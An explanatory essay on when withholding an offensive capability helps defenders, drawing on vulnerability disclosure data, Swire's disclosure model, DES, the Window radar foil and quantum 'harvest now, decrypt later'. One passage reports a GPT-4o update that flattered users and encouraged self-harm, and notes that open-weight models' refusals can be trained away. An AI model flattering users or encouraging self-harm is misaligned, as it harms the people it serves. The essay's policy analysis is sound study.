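# When delaying an offensive capability helps defenders more than attackers

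## What does it mean to delay an offensive capability, and how could that help defenders?

An offensive capability is a technique, tool or model that makes some kind of attack possible or much easier. People who have one early sometimes hold it back to give those it threatens time to prepare. For example, a researcher might keep quiet about a flaw in widely used software, or an AI company might let only a few organisations use a model that is good at hacking. The delay can help defenders even if attackers eventually get the same capability through a leak or other people's work.

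The effect of delaying an offensive capability depends on both when attackers can use it and when defenders have protection in place. Defenders have a head start if the protection comes first, and are exposed in the meantime if it comes later. A delay helps when it pushes back the attackers' date further than the defenders' date. If it pushes both back equally, the period of exposure starts later but lasts just as long, and if defenders lose more time than attackers, the delay makes matters worse. Even sceptics tend to accept that restrictions gain some time. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a critical paper on the governance of AI models that can hack, concedes this. Most of the disagreement is about who makes better use of that time.

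Those who control a capability can delay it in four ways:

- They can decline to build it, as when a government leaves a biological weapon undeveloped while its laboratories carry on with vaccines.
- They can decline to publish it, as when the finder of a software flaw tells only the maker and allows a fixed period for a repair.
- They can decline to use it. The Royal Air Force had foil strips that flood radar with false echoes in 1942, and kept them out of its raids until July 1943 for fear that German bombers would copy them.
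- They can release it to some people first, as Anthropic did when it gave selected organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview.

All four involve a tradeoff. When fewer people know about a capability, the secret is likely to last longer, but fewer defenders can work on protecting against it. A weapon that nobody has built is hard to steal, but it is also hard to test a defence against. If fifty companies have access to a model, they can practise with the model itself, but employees at any of them could leak it.

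### From a flaw to an installed patch

Much of the vocabulary comes from software security, because people in that field routinely delay publication. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could use. The flaw does no damage until someone turns it into an exploit, a working method of attack. The usual fix is a patch, a change to the software that removes the flaw, but it protects only those who install it.

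CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated the disclosure of security flaws since 1988, divides the process into six phases. A researcher discovers the flaw, then reports it to the vendor (the company that makes the product) or to an intermediary. An analyst checks the report and prioritises it. The vendor develops and tests a remedy. The public learns of the flaw and the remedy together. Finally, users install the patch, which they must do to be protected.

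*Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) describes an older practice, full disclosure, in which the discoverer told everyone about a flaw at the same time, possibly without warning the vendor. Today nearly all coordinated disclosure schemes give vendors a fixed period to release a patch before the public learns of the flaw. An agreement to keep silent until a set date is called an embargo. CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* supports waiting because knowledge of a flaw can help attackers if the people who run the software have no way to remedy it. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) stresses that the finder and vendor need trusted channels, since information can leak while they are still talking.

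Attackers, meanwhile, may already have found the flaw on their own. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, recount an earlier study by Bilge and Dumitraş, who searched records from 11 million computers and identified 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. Those attacks went on for 312 days on average. Once the flaws became public, the volume of attacks rose by as much as five orders of magnitude, a hundred-thousandfold. Secrecy had failed against the few attackers who already knew, and yet it seems to have kept out almost everybody else. (The study looked only at flaws that somebody was already exploiting, so it gives no idea how often secrecy holds.)

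Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, who work at Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, used public records to study how often attackers exploit a vulnerability before a patch is available. They collected 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation and found a dated record of a patch for only 15.7% of them. After they set aside unreliable dates and pairs whose order they could not establish, the patch came first in 307 cases and exploitation came first in 59, by a median of 7.6 days. These counts may understate how often attackers came first, because most of the exploitation dates only mark the day a catalogue listed the flaw, and the first attack may have come long before. The date that matters most to exposure is when each organisation installed the patch, and that is not public. Not every organisation patches quickly, and NIST, the American standards agency, observes that managers and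 security staff often disagree about the value and timeliness of patching.

### Why some AI models cannot be recalled

A trained AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers called weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes them as the parameters that define how the model behaves and capture what it has learned. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send in requests, which lets the developers watch for misuse, cut off a user or withdraw the model. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, and anyone can download and run them.

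Releasing a model's weights cannot be undone. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which runs on its own servers, then went back to the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading over 3 million times a month, because nobody can reliably stop people from using and sharing existing copies. Users of an open-weight model can also switch off its external filters and train it further until its built-in refusals disappear. A developer that opens a model in steps can therefore reconsider only until it releases the weights.

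Other developers' open-weight models also limit what any one company can achieve by waiting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best proprietary ones, and *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put the gap at less than a year. These comparisons are general, so a particular skill, such as finding software flaws, may spread faster or slower.

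Defenders often want to use the withheld model themselves, which is less true of a weapon such as a nerve agent. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a model's ability to find vulnerabilities helps attackers exploit them and also helps defenders patch them first. Attackers have an advantage, however, because they can tolerate a tool that fails half the time, while operators in critical sectors need reliable tools and lack standard methods for assuring their quality. Withholding such a model from everyone delays some defensive work as well as attacks.

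### Where the idea comes from

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought it probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, given many independent states and limited surveillance. A ban that is sometimes broken is good enough for some dangers, such as chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single breach could end humanity if the technology is a machine that copies itself in the wild. He argued that people can still influence how fast technologies develop and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. He called this policy differential technological development, and Nielsen (2024) traces the term to Bostrom's paper.

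Bostrom's main example was molecular nanotechnology, where he wanted defences in place before many independent powers had the means of attack. He imagined a laboratory that has just built a general-purpose assembler, at a time when destructive replicators are far easier to make than an immune system against them. He proposed limiting what people may do with assemblers until countermeasures are in place, rather than banning them, and he was prepared to see states enforce these limits by force. He also held that a development that helps offence and defence equally is neutral for security, unless it comes from a country one has reason to trust.

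In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) extended the principle from the literature on human extinction to ordinary technology policy. Their model is climate change, where governments changed the outcome by advancing low-emission technologies ahead of others. In their own summary of the paper, they distinguish risk-increasing technologies from three kinds that reduce risk. Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself, defensive technologies reduce its effects without changing it, and substitutes offer similar benefits with less danger. They concede that the approach works only if somebody can foresee what a technology will do and alter its timing. They find both feasible in some cases, and think that a change in timing can help even late in a harmful technology's spread.

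In April 2025, Helen Toner, then at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposed a more specific version of this idea for AI in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She suggested that governments think in terms of adaptation buffers, the time between a capability's first demonstration, usually at great expense, and its wide availability. She was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models from malicious users indefinitely. Toner objected that although the best model keeps getting more expensive, the cost of matching any fixed level of performance falls quickly. A task that first needs a world-class computing cluster may run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. If the worry is a fixed level, such as enough skill to help a novice attack a power grid, a permanent barrier has to cover more and more people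 and machines, and it becomes less effective over time.

Toner still sees value in delay, and wants defenders to use the buffer for measures such as better security at infrastructure companies, screening of synthetic DNA orders, and stockpiles of protective equipment. (She offers these as a sketch and says she is no expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.) The buffer gets longer if developers hold back wide availability for a while, or if forecasters recognise earlier that a capability is coming. Earlier recognition gives defenders more time without withholding anything. She acknowledges that the buffer may still be too short, for instance if a new technique suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

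Differential access, a proposal from cybersecurity policy, focuses on who gets a capability first rather than when it is released. Developers would promote low-risk tools widely, vet and monitor the users of riskier ones, and give only a few trusted defenders access to the most dangerous. Those defenders would still get access because a ban on everyone would leave them facing attackers who had stolen the model or built their own. OpenAI's staged release of the language model GPT-2 was an early version of a related approach, and *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) calls it the canonical example of using time as a policy instrument. Commey adds that early access gives the chosen defenders an exclusive head start only if their protection is running before attackers find another route to the capability and before the public release.

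### Counting the days of exposure

Some arithmetic makes the puzzle easier to handle. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and none of the works above contains it.

Suppose attackers will be ready to use a capability on day A, and defenders will have protection in place on day D. Exposure is then D − A days, or zero if the defenders are ready first. Now somebody imposes a delay of L days. It holds attackers back for a share h of that time and costs defenders a share c of it, with both shares between zero and one. Attackers are ready on day A + hL and defenders on day D + cL, which gives

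exposure after the delay = (D − A) − (h − c) × L, and never less than zero.

The share h is below one whenever attackers can get the capability another way. Commey's list of other routes includes theft, leaks, independent development, access through intermediaries and a rival's release. The share c is above zero when defenders need the withheld capability to prepare, or when nobody has told them there is anything to prepare for. The table uses A = 30, D = 120 and L = 60.

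| Case | h | c | Attackers ready | Defenders ready | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | – | – | day 30 | day 120 | 90 days |
| Attackers lose all the time, defenders none | 1 | 0 | day 90 | day 120 | 30 days |
| Both lose all of it | 1 | 1 | day 90 | day 180 | 90 days |
| Attackers lose a quarter, defenders three quarters | 0.25 | 0.75 | day 45 | day 165 | 120 days |

In the third row, which is the puzzle from the beginning, everything happens two months later and the exposure is unchanged. In the last row, the delay sets attackers back 15 days but defenders 45, so the exposure grows by 30 days. Someone who watched only the attackers would still call that delay a success. Even the perfect delay in the second row is too short to close the gap. A perfect delay would have to last 90 days to do that, and a delay with h at 0.75 and c at 0.25 would have to last 180.

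The calculation so far assumes that every day of exposure does equal harm, which favors the delay. Suppose the delay works perfectly and cuts exposure from 90 days to 30, but attackers use the two extra months to choose targets and write tools, so that each day of exposure does four times the damage. Those 30 days then do as much harm as 120 ordinary ones, which is more than the 90 there would have been without the delay. A threefold increase in daily damage would be enough to cancel the benefit.

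Using a single A and a single D is also a simplification. Commey distinguishes well-resourced attackers, who look for another route when blocked, from opportunists, who attack only when access is easy. The same delay can hold back nearly all opportunists but hardly any well-resourced attackers, so h depends on which type of attacker is the concern. Defenders also vary, from those who install a patch the same day to those who never do.

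The arithmetic implies four conditions for a delay to help defenders. First, secrecy must keep h close to one, so attackers must not get the capability before the delay ends, whether through a leak, rediscovery (finding it independently) or a substitute such as a rival's model. Second, attackers must not be able to use the wait to make each remaining day of exposure so much more damaging that the saving disappears. Third, defenders must coordinate to keep c close to zero, which requires everyone who has to act to hear of the danger and act during the delay. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) point out in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* that exploiting an existing weakness typically takes less coordination than a comprehensive defence. Fourth, defenders must have a protective measure that they can deploy already or finish in time, because without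 one there is no day D and the delay only postpones the exposure.

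## Can defenders be told while attackers are kept in the dark?

Many experts in computer security hold that there is "no security through obscurity", because outsiders who can examine a system will find its faults and help to fix them. Soldiers have the opposite slogan, "loose lips sink ships", from the Second World War. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the law professor Peter Swire (2004) asked when each side is right. His answer depends on how much disclosure helps attackers, by pointing out a weakness they would otherwise have missed, and how much it helps defenders, by teaching them a fix or alerting more of them to the problem. Each effect can be high or low, which gives four cases.

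| | Defenders gain little from disclosure | Defenders gain a lot from disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| **Attackers gain little** | Public domain: disclosure hardly matters | Open source: publish |
| **Attackers gain a lot** | Military: keep it secret | Information sharing: try to tell only defenders |

An unpatched software flaw usually falls under information sharing, since disclosing it would help both attackers and defenders. An army can check who its own people are, tell only them about a flaw, and order them to act. A software company often has millions of users it has never met. Any warning that reaches all of them will also reach attackers, and the company cannot order anyone to install a patch. In Swire's account, disclosure therefore helps defenders more when they are numerous, scattered and under nobody's command, while secrecy works better when they form a hierarchy.

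### Why secrets wear out faster on computers

Swire also thought that secrecy protects best against a first attack. A hidden gun position may surprise the first patrol, but the survivors will tell the next one where it is. In a physical war each attempt is dangerous and expensive, so attackers may get few. On a computer network they can probe a firewall repeatedly with almost no risk or expense, and they can buy a copy of mass-market software and study it at home for as long as they like. They can also share what they learn, as Swire had already discussed in a 2001 draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*.

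The amount attackers learn from each attempt varies, and Swire called it L. *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, highlighted his example of surveillance, where secrecy helps a great deal. People who don't know that somebody is listening learn very little about the surveillance from each conversation, so the listener can keep the secret for a long time.

Dave Aitel of the security firm Immunity disliked the comparison with physical security. He asked Swire whether he knew if he had been hacked that day, and then whether he knew if anyone had stolen his chair (Aitel 2004). Someone can copy a secret without removing it, so people keeping a flaw quiet may get no signal when an attacker finds it, and may keep waiting after the delay has stopped protecting anyone.

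### A secret that lasted about sixteen years

IBM developed a cipher called the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974, and the American government adopted it as a national standard in 1977. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) disclosed that the IBM team had known by 1974 of a powerful attack, differential cryptanalysis, and had designed the cipher to withstand it. After discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), which gave IBM technical advice, the designers published the whole cipher but not the reasons for its design, because those reasons would have revealed the attack.

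DES encrypts a message in 64-bit blocks, over sixteen rounds, using a secret 56-bit key. Each round mixes in unknown key bits, so an attacker can't follow a single message through the cipher for long. Differential cryptanalysis instead tracks the difference between two messages.

1. The attacker gets the target's machine to encrypt two messages that differ in a pattern of the attacker's choosing.
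2. Each round combines the same key bits, k, with both messages, a and b. It does so with an operation called XOR, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. Since (a XOR k) XOR (b XOR k) = a XOR b, the key cancels out, and the attacker can work out the difference without knowing the key.
3. The bits then go through eight lookup tables called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. Some input differences produce a particular output difference unusually often. For one input difference in the first S-box, 8 of the 32 possible pairs give the same output difference, where an even spread over the sixteen possibilities would give 2.
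4. The attacker strings such likely steps together to predict the difference between the two encrypted messages. A pair that matches the prediction gives away information about the key, and enough pairs give away the key itself.

The IBM team could not remove these patterns, so it made them rare. It chose S-boxes in which any given input difference leads to the same output difference in at most 8 of its 32 pairs, a probability of one quarter. It also wired the rounds together so that a difference would spread through an average of at least 1.6 S-boxes per round. An attacker needs the prediction to hold for about twelve rounds, which involves about nineteen S-boxes. If the S-boxes behave independently, the chance of that is at most (1/4)^19, or about one in 275 billion.

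Two Israeli researchers, Biham and Shamir, found the method independently and published it in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (1990). They could break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer, and any version with up to fifteen rounds faster than by trying every key. They later found an attack on the full sixteen-round cipher, but it requires the target's own machine to encrypt about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker, which Coppersmith considers infeasible.

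Several circumstances made it possible to protect users of DES without telling them anything. The designers could build the defence into a single standard before anyone adopted it, so nobody had to install a patch later. Few people had to keep the secret. Coppersmith names ten developers at two IBM sites, along with several consultants, whereas far more companies had to share the secret of Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in computer processors. The defence also revealed little about the attack. Outsiders who studied the S-boxes worked out several of the design rules, but the attack method stayed out of the open literature until about 1990. A software patch reveals much more, because an attacker can compare the old program with the new one and see what changed.

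The secrecy also led many people to suspect that IBM was hiding a trapdoor in the cipher, and Coppersmith wrote partly to end that suspicion. Meanwhile, the designers of other ciphers did not learn that there was an attack to defend against. Researchers used differential methods on FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT, in 1988 and again in 1990. In the terms of the arithmetic above, c was zero for users of DES, whose protection was ready from the start, but the years of secrecy gave no protection to anyone who relied on a weaker cipher. This was partly deliberate. Coppersmith says that publication would have weakened the United States' advantage over other countries in cryptography.

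Coppersmith helped design DES and admits to strong opinions about it, but anyone can test the S-boxes, and their strength supports his account. We can be less sure that the attack stayed secret. Nobody published it for about sixteen years, but a foreign intelligence service that found it would also have had good reason to keep quiet.

### How often do two people find the same flaw?

Many people search for flaws in web browsers and phones, so a flaw in one of those is less likely to stay secret. In 2017, two research teams tried to measure that likelihood and got very different answers.

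In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied a private collection of more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016. The exploits all used flaws that had no public patch when the owners acquired them, and the researchers checked which flaws had since become public. After a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile. The exploits and their flaws had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years, though about a quarter lasted less than a year and a half and another quarter more than nine and a half years.

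Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used the records of software projects instead. They collected 2,679 vulnerabilities, nearly all of high or critical severity, and found that at least two separate parties had reported 340 of them, or 12.7%. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. It was only 3.5% for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, but that figure rests on 2 cases out of 57.

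These numbers come from a revised version of the study. The original put the rate for Chrome, Firefox and Android at 15 to 20% within a year, as The Hill reported in *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*, and people still quote it. After critics found problems, Herr and Schneier (2017) admitted in *What You See Is What You Get* that they had trusted the label "duplicate" in Chrome's database. Google's automatic testing system had filed many of those duplicates itself, and others were repeat reports from one person. Their first correction gave Chrome a rate of 6 to 9%, and the full manual check raised it to 10.8%. They also withdrew a claim that rediscovery of the American government's secret flaws might account for up to a third of all previously unknown flaws that attackers were using each year. Nobody outside the government knows what its collection contains,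 so they had no basis for applying their rates to it.

Even after the correction, the Chrome rate is nearly twice RAND's and the Android rate is almost four times RAND's. Much of the gap probably comes from what each team counted. The flaws RAND studied belonged to a specialist group that sought exploits for actual operations, and about 60% were in closed-source software, mostly Microsoft's. Herr and colleagues studied open-source programs, and many of those flaws came from people hunting for rewards, who may tend to find the easier ones. RAND also measured how often the public finds flaws that one private group already holds, whereas Herr and colleagues measured how often any two parties report the same flaw.

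A more basic problem with RAND's method is that researchers can see that an outsider has found a flaw only if the outsider discloses it, and rival governments and criminals generally don't. The 5.7% is therefore better read as a minimum. Herr and colleagues also object that the dataset is small, with usable dates for only about 127 of the flaws, or roughly 9 a year, and that it is secret, so other researchers cannot check it.

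The higher rates are probably too low for a similar reason. People rarely report a flaw once a patch is out, and criminals do not report flaws at all, so these discoveries go uncounted. Records can also be incomplete. Two parties found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, yet the project's records credit only one of them. Other errors make the rates too high, since reward hunters sometimes submit one flaw under several names, and researchers who follow each other's work are not fully independent. Less serious flaws seem to attract more duplicate reports. The bounty company Bugcrowd gave Herr and colleagues duplicate rates of 16.9% for its most severe category and 28.1% for the next.

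### The chance that a secret survives

The industry's usual embargo is 90 days. Most rediscovery in the Chrome and Android data came early, so a quarter of the yearly rediscovery rate would understate the risk over that period. For Chrome, the share of vulnerabilities with a second finder was 6.9% after one month, 9.5% after three and 10.2% after a year. For Android, it was 13.9%, 20.2% and 21.9%.

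The next table gives the chance that nobody else reports or publishes a given flaw. The five-year figures are extrapolations that assume each year is as risky as the first. RAND appears twice because its two findings lead to different answers.

| Basis | 90 days | One year | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 5.7% of a stockpile lost in a year | over 99% | 94% | 75% |
| RAND, average life of 6.9 years | 96% | 87% | 48% |
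| Chrome | 90.5% | 90% | 58% |
| Android | 80% | 78% | 29% |

If secrets last 6.9 years on average and the risk of losing them is constant, about 13% end in the first year. That is more than double RAND's own stockpile figure and close to Herr and colleagues' 12.7%. The two RAND findings do not fit a single constant rate, so the 75% in the top row looks optimistic. The five-year figures for Chrome and Android are also weak. Rediscovery appears to level off after a few months, but that may only be because vendors have released patches by then and people stop reporting the flaw.

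For a single flaw and a 90-day embargo, then, secrecy is a reasonable bet on any of these estimates. The odds get worse as the number of flaws grows. If a company is keeping twenty flaws secret, and each has Chrome's 90.5% chance of going three months without being found by someone else, the chance that none of them is found is about 14%. Herr and colleagues make a similar point about Android, which had 287 recorded flaws of high or critical severity in 2016. At a rediscovery rate of 6%, other people would have found 17 of them, and at 21.9% they would have found 63. These figures don't include theft, which is how the NSA lost the exploit that later made the WannaCry worm possible.

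### What AI does to rediscovery

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues argue in *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) that AI is undermining the conditions coordinated disclosure depends on: attackers don't already know the flaw, the vendor patches it before anyone else finds it, and users can install the patch faster than attackers can turn it into an exploit. With AI agents, they write, many different actors can find the same flaw independently and with little effort, and the time from patch to exploit has fallen from days or weeks to hours. They take these claims from earlier work and do not measure rediscovery themselves, so they give no new rediscovery rate to compare with those from 2017. Someone could get one by repeating Herr and colleagues' count on reports from 2025 and 2026.

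There are good reasons to expect rediscovery to become more common. Herr and colleagues observed that people often rediscover a flaw with similar tools or even the same one, and that a widely available tool is more likely to reach malicious users. They counted cases in which Google's automatic testing system and an outside researcher had both found the same flaw. A popular AI model is also a widely available tool. Two strangers who ask it for weaknesses in the same program may well get some of the same answers, so a defender who found a flaw that way should probably assume that others have it.

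As a rough illustration, suppose that AI multiplies the number of independent, equally capable searchers by ten, an invented figure. The chance that nobody else finds a given Chrome flaw during a 90-day embargo would fall from 90.5% to 0.905^10, or about 37%. Cutting the embargo to one month would raise the chance only to 49%, because so much rediscovery happens in the first few weeks. The vendor would also have a third of the time to write and test a patch, so a shorter embargo makes sense only if AI speeds up that work too.

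Over a longer period, AI might push the rediscovery rate back down, at least for well-maintained software. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of Chromium and Firefox, found that discovering and patching flaws makes it harder for attackers to find any. In an earlier simulation cited by Herr and colleagues, the rediscovery rate was 9% for immature software and below 1% for hardened code. Landolt and colleagues report that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities before the model's public release. At the old Firefox rate of 14%, someone else would have found about 38 of those anyway. That rate dates from 2012 to 2016 and may not apply to flaws found by AI, but each repaired flaw is one fewer for attackers to find in an up-to-date browser. When software is unmaintained, more people search it for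 flaws but nobody fixes the ones they find.

If rediscovery becomes common, attackers will learn less from publication, and more flaws will move from Swire's information-sharing case to his open-source case. Landolt and colleagues cite a model by Canann in which disclosure improves welfare only if unknown flaws are so easy to find that attackers will strike even without disclosure, and if enough users still install patches. Until a patch is available, CERT/CC's argument for waiting still applies, and the attacks that Bilge and Dumitraş traced suggest that keeping a flaw secret can stop most attackers from using it even after a few skilled groups have found it.

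Landolt and colleagues prefer giving defenders more capable tools to relying on their knowledge of particular flaws. In their game, an AI company chooses when each side gets its new model. The defender has more steps to complete than the attacker because it must test and install patches. Giving both sides the model at once does not help the defender and can leave it worse off, but giving it to the defender first does help. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the estimates of what AI can do for each side came from a panel of language models. This head start does not depend on keeping any one flaw secret, but it lasts only until attackers get a comparable model.

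## What do attackers do while they wait?

A delay gives time to attackers as well as defenders, and attackers can use it even if nobody leaks the secret. Some may already have the capability and be waiting for the right time to use it. Others can gather material that the capability will unlock later, or strike before the new defence is in place.

### Window, the weapon both sides had

A strip of foil half as long as a radar's wavelength reflects the radar's signal strongly, so a bundle of strips dropped from an aircraft can look like another bomber. In 1937, the physicist Frederick Lindemann prompted Winston Churchill to suggest the idea to a British committee on air defence. In early 1942, Joan Curran of the Telecommunications Research Establishment worked out a practical version, and the most effective design was strips of foil-backed paper 27 cm long and 2 cm wide. The British called it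 Window.

Lindemann, by then the government's leading scientific adviser, warned that the German air force would quickly copy Window and could use it to jam British radar in a new Blitz. Fighter Command and Anti-Aircraft Command, which had to defend British cities, shared his concern and kept the foil out of use until July 1943.

Bomber Command had good reasons to want Window sooner. British raiders had captured parts of a German Würzburg radar in February 1942, and later reconnaissance showed that all German radars worked in no more than three frequency ranges, which made them easy to jam. By early 1943, tests had shown that Window would be highly successful, according to Spartacus Educational's *Metallised Strips*. Meanwhile, bomber losses over Germany were barely sustainable.

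The argument shifted when Fighter Command got new radars with much shorter wavelengths, which planners expected to cope with German foil. The War Cabinet consented on 15 July 1943, according to the History Learning Site, and bombers first dropped Window on their way to Hamburg on the night of 24–25 July. A German radar station on Heligoland picked up what looked like 11,000 bombers. Searchlights wandered aimlessly, and the night fighters could not find the real aircraft.

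The RAF sent 791 bombers that night and lost 12, or 1.5%. Bomber Command had lost roughly 4 to 5% of its aircraft on major raids earlier in the year, and at a rate of 4.5% it would have lost about 36. The attacks on Hamburg over the following days killed about 40,000 people.

British secrecy about the foil strips did not keep the idea from Germany or Japan. German scientists had tested the same device, which they called Düppel, in about 1942, but Germany held it back for fear that Britain would use it in return. American and Japanese researchers had also developed their own foil, and the Japanese navy used it over the Solomon Islands in mid-1943.

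The delay probably still helped Britain, because Germany was holding back too. German bombers first dropped Düppel foil on 7–8 October 1943, about eleven weeks after Hamburg, and used it over London between February and May 1944. By then Britain had a large force of night fighters, which often found the bombers despite the foil. Düppel worked better at the Italian port of Bari in December 1943, where it deceived Allied radars. If Britain had used Window in 1942, German crews could have responded with Düppel before the new British radars were ready, though nobody can know whether they would have.

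The delay that gave Britain that protection also lost it bombers and crews. If Window had kept losses at 1.5% throughout the spring of 1943, about two of every three bombers lost would have come home. The delay probably caused fewer losses than that, because German defenders adapted soon after Britain began using Window. They sent single-seat fighters to wherever the foil was thickest, so that pilots could look for bombers against the light of the fires below. Engineers also added equipment to the Würzburg radar to counteract the foil. If Britain had used Window earlier, the Germans would have taken these measures earlier.

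Germany's defenders made poor use of the same delay. Germany had known for more than a year what foil could do to radar, but in July 1943 its ground and night-fighter radars still could not counter it.

The restraint depended on both countries having radars and cities to lose. A criminal gang with a new means of attack usually has no comparable reason to hold back, so a delay that relies on fear of retaliation will not stop it.

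### Recording now, reading later

Some attackers can benefit from a delay without having the capability. An eavesdropper who expects to own a quantum computer one day can record encrypted messages now and read them once they have one. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later". The White House executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (22 June 2026) names it as a risk to American information.

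The weak point is public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers agree on a secret key over an open line. They then use that key with a faster cipher to encrypt their messages. Anyone who records both the key exchange and the messages can read the messages later by breaking the exchange.

Public-key systems rely on calculations that are easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. RSA, a widely used system, relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors. Elliptic-curve systems use points on a curve, which can be added together by a fixed rule. The private key is a number, k, and the public key is a point, Q, which is the sum of k copies of a known point P, written Q = [k]P. An ordinary computer can quickly calculate Q from k, but it has no practical way to recover k from Q.

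A large quantum computer could do it with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in the 1990s. Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, sets out the steps:

1. The machine prepares two registers in a superposition, a quantum state that combines every possible pair of numbers (u, v).
2. It computes the point [u]P + [v]Q for all these pairs at once. Since Q = [k]P, the result equals [u + kv]P. Lowering u by k and raising v by 1 therefore leaves the point unchanged, which creates a repeating pattern that depends on k.
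3. It applies a Fourier transform, an operation that brings out repeating patterns. Most of the possible results cancel out, and those that carry information about k remain.
4. It measures the registers, and an ordinary computer then works out k from the result. One run succeeds more than half the time.

A related version of the algorithm finds the factors that protect RSA.

Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or approved a payment, use similar mathematics, but recording old signatures is generally less useful to an attacker than recording encrypted messages. The attacker has to forge a signature while people still accept that type of signature. Bitcoin is a partial exception because some of its public keys are already in a permanent public record. A future attacker could use them to calculate the private keys and take any coins the owners haven't moved to safety.

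### How many years of data are exposed?

Michele Mosca, a Canadian cryptographer, reduced the problem to three numbers. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the number of years an organisation needs to migrate to safe encryption, and z the number of years until a suitable quantum computer exists. Some data are exposed if

x + y > z.

Data sent t years from now must stay secret until year t + x. If the machine arrives in year z, before that period ends, an attacker who recorded the data can read them too early. The exposed data are those sent between year z − x and year y, when migration finishes, a total of x + y − z years of data.

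| Secrecy needed (x) | Migration (y) | Machine arrives (z) | Exposed data sent in | Amount exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 7 years | year 10 | years 0 to 7 | 7 years |
| 10 years | 7 years | year 15 | years 5 to 7 | 2 years |
| 10 years | 12 years | year 15 | years 5 to 12 | 7 years |

In the first row, the organisation finishes migrating three years before the machine arrives, but everything it sends before the migration is complete is still exposed. Delaying the machine by five years protects five years of that data, because the earliest messages no longer need protection by the time anyone can read them. In the last row, the organisation responds to the later date by letting its migration slip five years, and loses the whole benefit. This corresponds to a delay that slows defenders as much as attackers in the earlier exposure calculation.

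Changing the encryption cannot protect copies of data that an attacker already has. If records must stay secret for 25 years, migration takes seven and the machine arrives in ten, the formula gives 22 years of exposed data, 15 of them in the past. The formula assumes that somebody recorded the data. Intercepting and storing traffic costs money, so a spy agency is likely to choose its targets, and these figures are upper limits for any one organisation.

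### Is the migration fast enough?

Defenders have replacements for the vulnerable systems. In August 2024, NIST published its first three standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. FIPS 203 covers key exchange, and FIPS 204 and 205 cover signatures.

These methods have had less testing than the ones they replace. Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?* reports that two Belgian researchers broke SIKE, a candidate NIST had been considering, in 62 minutes without a quantum computer. One precaution is to combine old and new encryption, so that an attacker has to break both. Combining them takes more computing power, but NIST's October 2026 guidance allows it for particularly sensitive systems.

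The executive order requires American federal agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. It excludes national security systems, which have their own process. The remaining systems have until 2035, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Issues Marching Orders to Agencies for PQC Migration*. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) reports that Canada, Australia, Japan and the UK have set milestones between 2028 and 2030 for critical government systems, and that Google, Cloudflare and Microsoft aim to finish their own migrations in 2029. NIST says the American deadlines "leave little margin" and advises agencies to start with data that are especially sensitive or must stay secret for a long time.

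Nobody knows when a quantum computer will be able to break 256-bit elliptic-curve keys. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) cites a forecast that this will happen between 2027 and 2033, given certain assumptions about hardware and error correction. Craig Gidney, who studies quantum attacks at Google, is more cautious. He thinks the probability that such a machine will exist within years is between 10% and 50%.

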